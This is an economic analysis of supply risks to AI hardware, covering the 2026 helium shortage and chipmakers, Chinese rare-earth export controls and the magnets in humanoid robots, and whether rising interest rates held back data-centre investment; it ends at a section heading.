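
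Even a very high helium price hardly matters to chipmakers. In past shortages, helium peaked at more than $2,000 per thousand cubic feet. At $2,000, the whole chip industry's helium would cost about $2.4 billion a year. That is just over 1 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $192.6 billion.

Suppliers mostly responded by rationing, which the trade calls "allocation". ChemAnalyst's *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries* cites Kornbluth's count that at least half of the leading helium suppliers were rationing by late March. Balloon sellers and some laboratories lost supply first, while chipmakers had high priority. Joe Sachleben runs machines at the University of Chicago that use liquid helium to cool their magnets, and his supplier offered half of the previous year's amount. Because the magnets break if they warm up,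 he had to consider which machines to give up.

Some chipmakers got less protection. Polar, which makes chips for cars, the military and data-centre equipment, was planning to double its output when one of its three suppliers put it on allocation too. It is much smaller than TSMC or Samsung, which may have given it less power over suppliers. American helium exports meanwhile rose by 70 per cent from the start of the war, mostly to countries that make chips. Asian chipmakers therefore kept their factories supplied partly with helium that American users wanted.

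### Stocks, recycling and American gas

Liquid helium is difficult to store because it slowly boils off, and distributors generally have to move it within 45 days of liquefaction. Richard Brook of the consultancy Garrison Ventures estimated in March that chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth. Arisa Liu, who directs a Taiwanese think tank, thought TSMC had enough for several months. Suppliers have larger reserves in three underground salt caverns, two in the United States and one in Germany. Iwatani, Japan's largest helium supplier, kept supplying its chipmaking customers partly from stockpiles in Japan and the United States.

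Six weeks after the shutdown was mid-April. At the end of July, more than 21 weeks after the shutdown, Asian factories had still avoided broad disruption. Cargoes already at sea would have added some weeks of supply, but factory stocks can't explain the whole period unless they were far larger than Brook thought.

Buyers turned mainly to American gas. By mid-July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang's (2026) analysis of customs data, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. Since ExxonMobil was already a qualified supplier, many factories could probably buy more from it without approving a new source. Air Liquide also opened a plant near Taichung on 27 March to give Taiwanese chipmakers a wider choice of helium sources, though it must have planned the plant long before the war.

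Recycling makes every other reserve last longer. A factory that recovers half of its helium needs only half as much fresh gas, so a six-week stock lasts twelve weeks. Several Chinese companies are developing systems that they say can recycle up to 98 per cent of the helium. It is unclear how much recycling equipment the large Asian factories had in March, and installing it in a working factory is slow and expensive. Helium was probably too cheap before the war for most of them to find recycling worthwhile.

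### The warnings of March and the output since

In March, Tom's Hardware reported that chipmakers were running out of stocks and that the shortage would affect their factories within weeks. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thought chipmakers might have to prioritize AI chips over less profitable products. But SK Hynix said it had diversified its suppliers and secured enough inventory, and TSMC expected no notable impact.

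The companies had a strong incentive to reassure their customers, but events so far have been closer to what they said. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) found at the end of July that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad helium-related disruption.

Memory output in the following months supports this. Counterpoint estimates that DRAM shipments still grew by about 4 per cent in the third quarter, so Samsung's and SK Hynix's output can't have fallen far. The large growth in HBM volume is indirect evidence that TSMC kept up its output too, since it makes most of the dies that use HBM and customers would hardly have taken so much more memory if the supply of those dies had dropped.

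Shipments grew by only 4 per cent in the quarter, but they were already growing at about that pace at the end of 2025, before the war, and the shortage of factory space explains the slow growth well enough. A lack of helium could still have cut memory makers' output by a per cent or two without showing in these figures. It could also have raised the number of defective chips, which factories seldom disclose. A loss of a tenth or more of output would be difficult to hide in a year when customers were trying to buy all the memory they could.

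The forecasters who predicted trouble were roughly right about the size of the loss, but they underestimated how quickly suppliers would divert helium from other users to chipmakers.

### Energy and other materials from the Gulf

The war also threatened chipmakers' electricity. Taiwan buys about a third of its LNG from Qatar, according to QFC. Gas generates more than 40 per cent of the island's power, so Qatari gas accounted for roughly a seventh of it. In March, QatarEnergy suspended long-term contracts with buyers in South Korea and elsewhere. Taiwan and South Korea could buy gas from other suppliers at a higher price.

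Any increase in chipmakers' power bills was small compared with the change in chip prices. The cost of making a bit of DRAM kept falling despite the war, and Micron, which has large factories in Taiwan, still earned a very wide margin. A company with margins that wide will pay very high electricity prices before it shuts down a machine. Power cuts would be more serious than high prices, because an unplanned stop can ruin wafers that are halfway through months of processing.

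Other chip materials besides helium were also at risk. In March the South Korean government began to investigate supplies of 14 chipmaking materials and types of equipment that come largely from the Middle East. One was bromine, which chipmakers use to form circuits on the wafer. South Korea gets 90 per cent of its bromine imports from Israel, which is a party to the war.

### If the shortage lasts or spreads

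The next interruption could do more harm than these did, even if all of this evidence is correct. In each case, chipmakers got through by drawing on stocks and taking supplies from other users, and both can run out. The theory of essential inputs also allows for a steep fall in output once users have exhausted the alternatives.

Stocks are the weaker of the two protections, but a longer interruption gives factories more time to install recycling equipment and qualify new suppliers. In October the US Energy Department declared helium a critical material, which makes more federal financing available to producers (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). New gas fields will come too late for this shortage. Cliff Cain's company has drilled seven wells at a discovery in Minnesota, but CBS News reports that getting the helium to market will take years even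 if all goes well. A long outage is therefore probably most dangerous in the first year or so, after stocks have run out and before much new supply has arrived.

The 2026 shortage has entered that period. Brooke told CBS News that America's ability to supply the rest of the world depends partly on how much more gas the producers can recover from the caverns. Once those reserves run low, America can keep exports high only if it produces more or uses less.

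A wider interruption would be more serious than forecasters who follow the consensus assume, because chipmakers can outbid other users only while those users have enough helium to give up. With all Qatari helium missing, chipmakers need less than a third of what is left. If the United States' production of about 81 million cubic metres a year disappeared as well, only about 40 million would remain worldwide, a good part of it in Russia, and chipmakers use about 34 million. They would then compete with hospitals and weapons makers for nearly every container, and governments would probably decide who got it.

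That would take a second disaster, but a smaller accident could do some of the same damage. Most American helium comes from a single facility in Wyoming. Wang points out that Asian chipmakers have exchanged one concentrated source for another by replacing Qatari helium with American helium. Taiwan's history suggests that buyers easily return to relying on a concentrated source. Its dependence on Qatar nearly doubled over four years that included the 2022 helium shortage.

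Supply from Qatar seems to be improving for now. Its LNG exports were heading for 3.3 million tonnes in November, about half the prewar level, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). Many of the tankers pass through the strait with their tracking systems off. Satellite images showed heat at nine of the 14 LNG units, according to TASS's *Qatar's LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to helium supply, because working gas units can produce helium again, but exporting it still requires insulated containers and ships willing to carry them out of the Gulf. In late October, Marketplace still described Qatar's supply as cut off.

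If chipmakers did run short, AI hardware would be partly protected because, as Deng suggested, a factory would save its helium for the most profitable products. The big accelerator designers take only a small share of the most advanced processor dies, so TSMC could lose a tenth of its output and still supply them in full by making fewer phone and PC chips. Memory makers have much less room to shift supply in this way. If AI data centres take about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, as Engadget reports, keeping them fully supplied through a 10 per cent fall in output would cut all other buyers' supply by a third.

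## Rare-earth export controls and the supply of robots

Chipmakers got through the helium shortage largely because they could buy American gas that other users wanted. Robot makers would find Chinese magnets much harder to replace, because China makes nearly all of the world's strong magnets. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for many of them, and within three weeks Tesla reported that the rule was affecting its humanoid robot, Optimus. Yet all the humanoids shipped that year would have needed well under 1 per cent of China's magnet exports.

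### Why robot joints use neodymium

Stronger magnets give an electric motor more torque (turning force) for its size. This is especially valuable in a robot, because the shoulder has to lift the motors in the elbow and hand. Robot makers therefore choose rare-earth magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. The research firm IDTechEx finds rare-earth magnets in over 95 per cent of the motors in humanoids, and says they also provide smoother torque, which helps with precise movement.

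Heat weakens these magnets. A robot holding a heavy box still has current flowing through its joints, so the coils get hot even though nothing is moving. Adding dysprosium or terbium increases a magnet's coercivity, its resistance to losing its magnetism, but replaces some of the neodymium and slightly reduces the magnet's strength. According to Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, a gram of terbium has the same effect as 2.5 grams of dysprosium but costs more than four times as much.

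Alden estimates that a humanoid robot needs 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnets. These contain 0.57 to 1.3 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium (a similar metal that does the same job) and only 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium. Robot makers don't disclose which grade of magnet they use, so Alden inferred it from the temperature limits of one manufacturer's motors. If the real grade is one step higher or lower, the dysprosium figure could change by up to half.

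### From ore to magnet

Rare-earth ore is fairly widespread. Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey, puts world mine production in 2025 at 390,000 tonnes, including 270,000 from China and 51,000 from the United States. China's share rises at each later stage of production. The International Energy Agency's *Rare Earth Elements*, which counts only the four main magnet metals, puts China's share in 2024 at 60 per cent of mining, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of sintered magnets. Sintered magnets, which factories press from powder and bake, are the strongest kind. China made only about half of them in 2005, and Japan made nearly all the rest.

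Rare earths are difficult to refine because they are chemically so alike that a refinery has to pass them through a long series of solvent tanks to separate them. The ore also yields large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for less than $2 a kilogram, so a refinery producing neodymium has to find buyers for those metals too. Manufacturers then turn the refined oxide into metal, alloy it, grind it to powder, and press, bake, cut and coat the magnets to suit a particular motor. Few companies outside China make the machinery for this work, and delivery can take years.

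Mining rare earths does little to secure supply without the later stages of production. According to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026), the United States mined about 13 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2025, but no American company produced dysprosium, terbium or the other heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities. China depends on Myanmar for some of its heavy rare earths. Myanmar mined over 40 per cent of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and border closures interrupted the trade at the end of that year. Heavy rare earths could therefore run short even if China approved every export licence.

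### Which controls still apply

On 4 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, and magnets that contain them. Neodymium was not on the list, but the rule covers heat-resistant neodymium magnets containing dysprosium or terbium.

On 9 October the Commerce Ministry announced much wider controls, adding holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium, and a range of refining equipment. The addition of holmium closed off a substitute that many magnet makers had been adopting for the metals on the April list. From December, foreign companies would also have needed a Chinese licence to trade their own products if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the value. A $1,000 motor would reach that threshold with one dollar's worth of controlled metal. The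 ministry planned to review applications case by case when the material was for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, which include all the leading AI accelerators.

Soon after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025, China paused the October controls for a year but apparently kept the April ones (Howe, 2025, *China's October rare earth exports rise 9% from September*). On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause by only two months (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

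| Measure | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for seven elements and magnets containing them | April 2025 | In force |
| Five more elements, refining equipment, the 0.1 per cent rule and chip reviews | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Tighter controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) | January 2026 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to ten American entities | June 2026 | In force from 22 June 2026 |

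The ten U.S. entities on China's export control list include the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the motor maker Aveox, and Jaia Robotics, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ban also bars companies in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use goods to them. In Telegraph India's *China targets US rare earth and other firms with new export controls*, George Chen of the Asia Group, an advisory firm, called the effect "quite symbolic" because most of the companies serve the American military and wouldn't do business in China anyway. None of them is a major maker of humanoids. The listing could do more harm to future supply through higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects, which Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* warns of.

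How strictly China applies the April rule matters as much as the rule itself. Johnston notes that by late 2025 China had begun issuing general licences to selected exporters. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s Jan-July rare-earth exports fall 10%* (2026) promised to approve applications for legitimate civilian use. This promise leaves officials wide discretion over which uses count as legitimate and how long approval takes.

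### A short stoppage and a lasting American shortfall

China's magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025. Some carmakers slowed or temporarily closed factories because they couldn't get magnets. Exports then recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August and 5,774 in September, according to Telegraph India's *China’s rare earth magnet exports dip 6.1% in September* (2025). The September figure was 17.5 per cent higher than a year earlier.

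The total loss was modest. Exports for the first nine months were 39,817 tonnes, 7.5 per cent less than in the same months of 2024, a shortfall of about 3,200 tonnes or three weeks of normal shipments. The IEA puts the full-year total at 57,000 tonnes, so exports must have averaged about 5,700 tonnes a month in the last quarter, roughly 20 per cent above the average for the first nine months of 2024. By December, China had made up nearly all of the lost volume. Carmakers still had to stop work in the spring because many had no quick substitute for the magnets and too few in stock to cover even a brief interruption.

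China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, though China was restricting sales to the United States and Japan, according to *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026). The table combines figures for exports to the United States from Bloomberg's *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026), UNN's *China's rare earth magnet exports to US hit nine-month high* and MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The figures for August 2025 and July 2026 are calculated from the percentage changes in the MiningMX article.

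| Period | Magnet exports to the United States, tonnes a month |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024, average | 586 |
| August 2025 | about 590 |
| September 2025 | 421 |
| October 2025 | 656 |
| January to June 2026, average | 479 |
| July 2026 | about 640 |
| August 2026 | 512 |

The first-half average was 18 per cent below normal. MiningMX reports a sharp drop in August 2026, but July was unusually high, and the two months averaged about 576 tonnes, almost the old level. Monthly figures vary too much for a single month to show a change of policy. They also exclude magnets inside finished products, so some of the shortfall may be magnets that now reach America inside Chinese motors.

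Japan's position looks worse. It received 212 tonnes in August, 17 per cent less than a year earlier, after a 52 per cent fall in July, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). It also lost nearly half of its Chinese supply of rare-earth compounds in August. Japan is the second-largest producer of sintered magnets, with about 5 per cent of the world total, so restrictions on it can also reduce the supply of magnets made outside China.

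### Prices inside and outside China

Export controls should make a material cheaper at home than abroad, because some of what exporters can't ship stays on the domestic market. The IEA found a growing gap between Chinese and foreign prices in 2025. Foreign buyers kept paying a significant premium for magnets from outside China even after trade recovered.

The average price of dysprosium oxide fell in 2025, from $257 to $239 a kilogram, according to Johnston, whose prices seem to be Chinese export prices. Terbium oxide rose from $812 to $1,010, and neodymium-praseodymium oxide from $55 to $69. Dysprosium prices would be expected to fall if licensing kept metal in China, although magnet makers have also learned to use less dysprosium.

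Export revenue gives another rough indication of price. China's exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds fell 8.7 per cent in volume in the first ten months of 2026 but rose 46.4 per cent in value, according to ANI's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026). The average value per tonne therefore rose about 60 per cent. Part of the increase could come from a shift towards more expensive metals, and the figures don't include magnets.

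These price changes matter little to a robot maker. At the 2025 price, even 79 grams of dysprosium costs less than $20. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) similarly calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. Carmakers stopped their factories because they had no magnets to install.

### Rare earths in chips and data centres

Chip factories use small amounts of several rare earths. They polish wafers with cerium oxide and coat the inside of etching chambers with yttrium oxide, which resists the corrosive gases. Many of their machines and vacuum pumps also contain rare-earth magnets. Cerium is cheap and is not among the elements China controls. Yttrium is a bigger concern because it has been on the April list from the start, and the IEA reports a sharp rise in its price. The yttrium market is so small that a modest increase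 in demand can move the price a lot.

A late shipment of yttrium would probably delay maintenance before it stopped a production line. Memory output was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, so any loss of chip output from the April rule must have been small. Optical networks use erbium to amplify signals in long fibre links. Erbium is on the suspended October list, so it could become harder to get in January.

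The IEA estimates that full use of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including over $350 billion in data centres. It added up the sales of products that contain rare-earth magnets and assumed that China refused the licences. In servers, these magnets are in parts such as hard disks and cooling fans. The estimate is best read as an upper limit because it counts a missing fan magnet as the loss of the whole server, though manufacturers could use flash storage or fans with weaker magnets.

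### Tesla's missing magnets

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors on 22 April 2025 that China's rare-earth export controls had affected the company's Optimus humanoid robot because "the Optimus actuators in the arm do use permanent magnets", according to Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025). China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use, and Tesla was applying for a licence, according to The Standard's *Musk says Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots affected by China's export curbs*. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) reported that exporters expected weeks of delay, but Tesla might wait six months or more, according to a Fortune article.

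Musk did not say how much Optimus production Tesla lost. He still hoped to build thousands of the robots by the end of that year, but output fell far short. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and was not yet doing much useful work in Tesla's factories. So almost ten months after the first controls, the robot's abilities were at least as serious a limit as its supply of parts. Tesla is the only well-known robot maker to have reported a disruption, so its case is weak evidence about the industry.

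### How many robots China's exports could supply

Most research firms' counts of humanoids shipped in 2025 are between 10,000 and 20,000. At Alden's highest figure of 4.5 kilograms of magnets per robot, 20,000 robots would use 90 tonnes. That is 0.16 per cent of the magnets China exported that year, or less than six days of its reduced shipments to the United States in early 2026. A delayed licence can stop one company's production, as Tesla found, but the world's magnet supply is far from limiting robot output.

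Robot makers could need a large share of the magnets China exports to the United States if they meet their production targets. Tesla eventually wants to build a million robots a year, which would need 2,000 to 4,500 tonnes of magnets. In early 2026, China was exporting about 5,700 tonnes a year to the United States for all uses, so Tesla's robots alone would need roughly a third to four-fifths of that amount.

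Alden compares forecasts for humanoid robots worldwide in 2035 with current rare-earth supply. Goldman Sachs's main forecast of 1.4 million humanoids a year would use 1.7 per cent of today's supply of dysprosium and terbium, counting each gram of terbium as 2.5 grams of dysprosium. Bank of America's forecast of 10 million a year would use about 12 per cent, along with a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium. Electric cars already use about 31 per cent of the dysprosium and terbium, as much as 26 million humanoids a year would. Even the higher forecast looks manageable over nine years if supply keeps growing. Musk's prediction of 10 billion humanoids by 2040 would require mining on a far larger scale.

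Analysts cited by S&P Global warn that shortages of magnets and battery metals could delay mass production of robots beyond the manufacturers' timetables. That is plausible mainly because the timetables are ambitious. Adamas Intelligence's *Robotics remain the new frontier of medium to long term demand* expects annual robot sales to reach tens of millions or more by 2040, but says that some of the recent publicity from Tesla and others looked overblown. Adamas sells research on rare-earth markets, so it has some interest in high forecasts of magnet demand.

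### Gears, usefulness and money

Precision gears are another possible limit. McKinsey lists them among the parts with few specialised makers, while Alden argues that they are not a bottleneck for Western robot companies. Robot designs support Alden's view. Western humanoids tend to use high-ratio gears, which let a small motor produce a lot of torque, while Chinese ones often use larger motors with stronger magnets and very little gearing. Western companies would be unlikely to prefer the design that relies on gears if gears were the hardest part to obtain. A company short of magnets can also reduce the amount it needs by using more gearing. The lowest estimate, 2 kilograms of magnets per robot, corresponds to the high-ratio designs.

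Robots' limited usefulness is probably a more important constraint at present than the supply of rare earths. A factory has little reason to buy a thousand humanoids if they need constant supervision or work more slowly than people. Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up Figure AI's agreement with the carmaker BMW was apparently still in its infancy in April 2025, more than a year after the companies announced it. If robots became clearly profitable, their makers could outbid many other magnet users, since magnets are only a small part of a robot's cost.

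Robot companies differ widely in their access to funding. Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025, five months after the controls began, so magnet shortages had not deterred its investors. K-Scale Labs, a small humanoid robot company in California, closed later that year after it failed to raise more money. A magnet delay of several months could put a company like K-Scale out of business, because it would have to keep paying its engineers with no robots to sell.

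### Fewer robots, or more Chinese ones

Chinese robot makers don't need an export licence to buy magnets at home. If controls hold back foreign rivals, Chinese makers may sell more robots, and world output might hardly fall. Alden expects tighter controls on heavy rare earths to concentrate robot and electric-car production in China.

The April rule also encourages companies to buy finished parts from China. It covers magnets and materials, while the wider controls on parts and assemblies are in the October package, which is suspended. An American company that can't import magnets for its own motors may still be able to import complete Chinese actuators. Robot assembly could then stay in America while more of the manufacturing moves to China. *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* found no production of humanoid actuators in the United States, so many American assemblers may already be in this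 position.

It is much harder to show that the controls have caused a shift. Chinese companies made most of the humanoids shipped in 2025, but they also had cheaper components, nearby suppliers and government support. On the call where he discussed magnets, Musk also worried that Chinese companies would take most of the other places among the world's top ten robot makers. The rule was less than three weeks old at the time, so he could hardly have been describing its effect. So far, the controls seem to have strengthened an existing Chinese advantage without noticeably reducing the number of robots worldwide.

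A complete cut-off would force Western robot makers to compete with carmakers and the military for scarce magnets, and governments would probably favour the military. Chinese factories could make up for some of the lost production, but American buyers might refuse Chinese robots for security reasons.

### New mines, magnet plants and motors

Western governments are now paying for rare-earth production that private investors considered too risky. The price of neodymium oxide fell from $134 a kilogram in 2022 to $56 in 2024, which could ruin a new refinery with high costs. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to guarantee MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years, compared with that year's average market price of $69. The department is also taking a stake of about 15 per cent in the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *MP, USAR Stocks In Focus*.

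Several other projects followed:

| Date | Support or project |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | A $150 million US loan for heavy rare-earth separation at Mountain Pass, California |
| October 2025 | An Australian producer's plan for a heavy rare-earth plant in Malaysia |
| November 2025 | A $465 million US loan to expand heavy rare-earth production at a mine in Brazil |
| January 2026 | A $1.6 billion US agreement with USA Rare Earth, mostly a loan |

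MP Materials expects its large new magnet plant to start up in 2028. Serra Verde, a mine in Brazil, aims to produce 6,400 tonnes of rare-earth oxides a year by the end of 2027, but the West still has little capacity to separate rare earths. In 2026 the G7 countries set a target of getting less than 60 per cent of their rare earths from any single outside supplier by 2030. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) reports that refining outside China is growing from a small base, although world investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025.

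Magnet plants remain the weakest part of these plans. The IEA expects announced projects outside China to produce metals, alloys and magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths by 2035, roughly a third of what mines outside China could supply. If all of it went into magnets that are 30 per cent rare earths, it would yield about 60,000 tonnes of magnets, slightly more than China exported in 2025. But many of these projects may never open, and the IEA expects demand for magnet metals outside China to rise by half by then. It estimates that meeting this demand would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years.

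Engineers may reduce the need for rare earths. After China restricted exports in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold, and Japan eventually cut its demand by 30 per cent. Magnet makers can already halve the dysprosium in many magnets by concentrating it where the magnet needs it most. Robot makers could also use ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths. The motors would be about 30 per cent heavier for the same torque, which is probably acceptable in most joints but difficult in the hands. Motors with no permanent magnets suit cars better than robots, because they need current to maintain their magnetic field even when a joint is still. But if carmakers adopt these motors, more magnets will be available for robots.

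Until then, stockpiles are cheap insurance. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of vulnerable imports for all countries outside China would have a net running cost of about $200 million. Assuming a price of $100 a kilogram, the magnets for 10,000 humanoids would cost a company $2 million to $4.5 million. But each magnet fits a particular motor, so a start-up that redesigns its joints every year could end up with magnets it can't use.

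## What past interest-rate rises did to data-centre investment

A rise in interest rates affects nearly every company that builds or buys AI hardware. Rates have risen twice in the United States since 2022, and spending on data centres grew through both rises. But demand for AI was growing very fast over the same years, so it is unclear from the spending figures how much companies would have built if borrowing had stayed cheap. For that reason, the growth in spending is not enough to support some economists' conclusion that AI investment hardly responds to interest rates.

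### The path of interest rates

The US Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to between 5.25 and 5.5 per cent in July 2023, according to its *Open Market Operations*. It started cutting in September 2024 and had reached 3.5 to 3.75 per cent by December 2025. It kept the rate there in July 2026, though three of the twelve voters disagreed (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 16 September it raised the rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, its first increase in more than three years. WYSO's *The Fed raises interest rates for the first time* (2026) attributes the move to inflation, which the war with Iran had pushed back up and which was 3.4 per cent in August. A second increase may follow soon. Two officials wanted one in October, according to Mint's *Fed holds rates, says more data will help next decision*, and by early December investors fully expected one at that month's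 meeting.

The ten-year Treasury yield matters more to a company that sells long bonds, and it moved differently. The yearly averages below come from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. The last column shows the combined capital expenditure (capex) reported by two hyperscalers, Alphabet and Meta.

| Year | Policy rate at year's end | Ten-year yield, average | Capex of Alphabet and Meta |
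|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 1.45% | $44 billion |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 2.95% | $64 billion |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 3.96% | $60 billion |
| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 4.21% | $92 billion |
| 2025 | 3.5–3.75% | 4.29% | $164 billion |

The Federal Reserve cut its rate by 1.75 points between September 2024 and December 2025, yet the average ten-year Treasury yield was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024. In 2026 the yield rose from under 4 per cent in late February to a peak of 5.36 per cent on 7 October (Bloomberg, *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle*, 2026). Yields above 5.3 per cent were the highest since 2002 (The Straits Times, *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*, 2026). By early December the yield was 5.09 per cent (Bloomberg, *Big Banks See Treasury Rebound in 2027 as Fed Concludes Hikes*, 2026). A company issuing ten-year bonds to finance a data centre therefore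 got little relief from the cuts, and in 2026 its borrowing costs rose by much more than the Fed's quarter-point rise in September.

### Buildings and capital budgets

The US Census Bureau's monthly estimate of spending on data-centre construction, expressed as a yearly rate, was $9.3 billion in January 2021. It was $49 billion in August 2025 and $85 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. By October 2026 it had reached $105.2 billion, 94 per cent more than a year earlier (EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026)).

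Spending on ordinary offices, by contrast, fell by 35 per cent between January 2023 and August 2026, from about $70 billion to $45.8 billion. The Census Bureau's broad office category doesn't show this fall because it includes data centres. Spending in that category rose to $150.7 billion in August 2026, according to FRED's *Total Construction Spending*.

Sources disagree about when construction spending on data centres overtook spending on offices. *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026) gives April 2025, while BD+C's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* (2026) gives December. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres have led every month since September 2025, so they probably moved ahead in April and then fell back. According to Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026), the Census Bureau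 also revised its seasonally adjusted figures back to 2019 after BD+C's article appeared.

These figures leave out servers and racks, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre but are included in capex. Ma (2025) reported in *Powell suggested tech giants fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care* that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $78 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2025, 89 per cent more than a year earlier. The projections Horwich cited for the five largest investors imply growth of about 70 per cent a year between 2024 and 2027.

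One estimate for 2026 is much lower. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) cites the Bank for International Settlements, which puts investment by American hyperscalers and other AI companies at $800 billion, up from about $750 billion in 2025. Growth of 7 per cent would be a sharp slowdown. It is hard to reconcile with the construction figures, and the totals for the two years may not cover quite the same spending.

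### The case that rates hardly matter

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has made the best-known case that rising interest rates did not hold back data-centre investment. In Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers*, he shows that office construction began to fall soon after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in 2022, while data-centre construction kept growing. Slok attributes that growth to investors and hyperscalers expecting AI to earn more than the higher cost of capital. Apollo lends to data-centre projects and in 2025 agreed to buy a majority of the developer Stream Data Centers, so it benefits if other investors believe the boom can withstand high rates.

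In October 2025, just after a quarter-point cut, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said he didn't think data-centre spending was especially sensitive to interest rates. He argued that companies were building because they expected AI to raise productivity over the long run, and that "it's not about 25 basis points here or there". He also pointed out that these companies had real earnings, unlike many in the dot-com bubble.

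Powell is almost certainly right about a quarter-point change. In the earlier user-cost example, it adds $75, or 0.7 per cent, to a chip's yearly cost of $10,500, and hardly any buyer would cancel an order over that. But from 2021 to 2023 the policy rate rose by about twenty times as much, and the average ten-year yield by about ten times as much. His remark doesn't establish the effect of increases that large.

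The reaction to the rise of September 2026 looks similar so far. Bill Zartler, co-chief executive of Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which supplies power equipment to data centres, said that rates didn't seem to be affecting any of his customers (Asianet Newsable (2026)). He has a commercial interest in the boom and would be unlikely to say otherwise in a television interview. But Census data partly support him. Spending on power construction, which in theory should suffer early when borrowing costs rise, grew by 9.7 per cent in the year to August.

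### What the comparison with offices leaves out

Slok's comparison of offices and data centres does not isolate the effect of interest rates, because demand for the two also changed greatly, and in opposite directions. Office workers had started working from home during the pandemic, and by 2024 about a fifth of American office space was vacant, according to Moody's. Developers would have built fewer offices at any interest rate. Demand for data centres grew after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after the first rate rise.

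Suppose, with invented numbers, that demand for AI would have tripled spending on data-centre construction at the old interest rates, and that higher rates cut that higher level by a fifth. Spending would still have risen to 2.4 times its starting level, and a chart of it would look much like Slok's.

Data centres also have reason to respond less than offices to higher interest rates, because short-lived equipment makes up roughly 80 per cent of their yearly capital cost. Using the loan payments calculated earlier, raising the interest rate from 5 to 8 per cent adds about 12 per cent to the yearly cost of a whole data centre, compared with 27 per cent for a building alone. If companies' demand for capacity responded one for one to cost, they would end up with about 11 per cent less than they otherwise wanted. When construction is growing by 73 per cent a year, as it was in August 2026, a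 loss of that size amounts to less than three months of growth, which is too little to see by eye in the Census series.

Construction spending also lags the decisions behind it. The analyst Paul Kedrosky told BD+C that the steep growth of late 2024 and 2025 came from spending hyperscalers committed to in 2023 and early 2024. Anirban Basu, chief economist of a builders' association, likewise expects projects already approved to keep the boom going for at least the next few quarters, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*. Spending in October 2026 was about a quarter higher than in August, but companies had decided on nearly all of that work before the September rate rise. Some of the increase is also inflation, since Basu had already reported rising material and labour costs in Contractor's *Data Center Boom Drives Nonresidential Construction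 Growth in August* (2026).

High rates may have helped data centres in one respect. They discourage the construction of houses and offices, which leaves more electricians, steel and concrete for other projects. Horwich finds that housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have taken a falling share of the American economy. Non-residential construction outside data centres and power fell by 3.7 per cent in the year to October 2026. In *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026), Ken Simonson, an economist at another contractors' association, describes these other projects as "being held back". A data-centre developer might therefore pay more interest but find builders more easily. The fall in factory construction is less welcome because it includes chip plants, though much of it is probably the end of a building boom that government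 subsidies started.

### How tighter money could work through share prices

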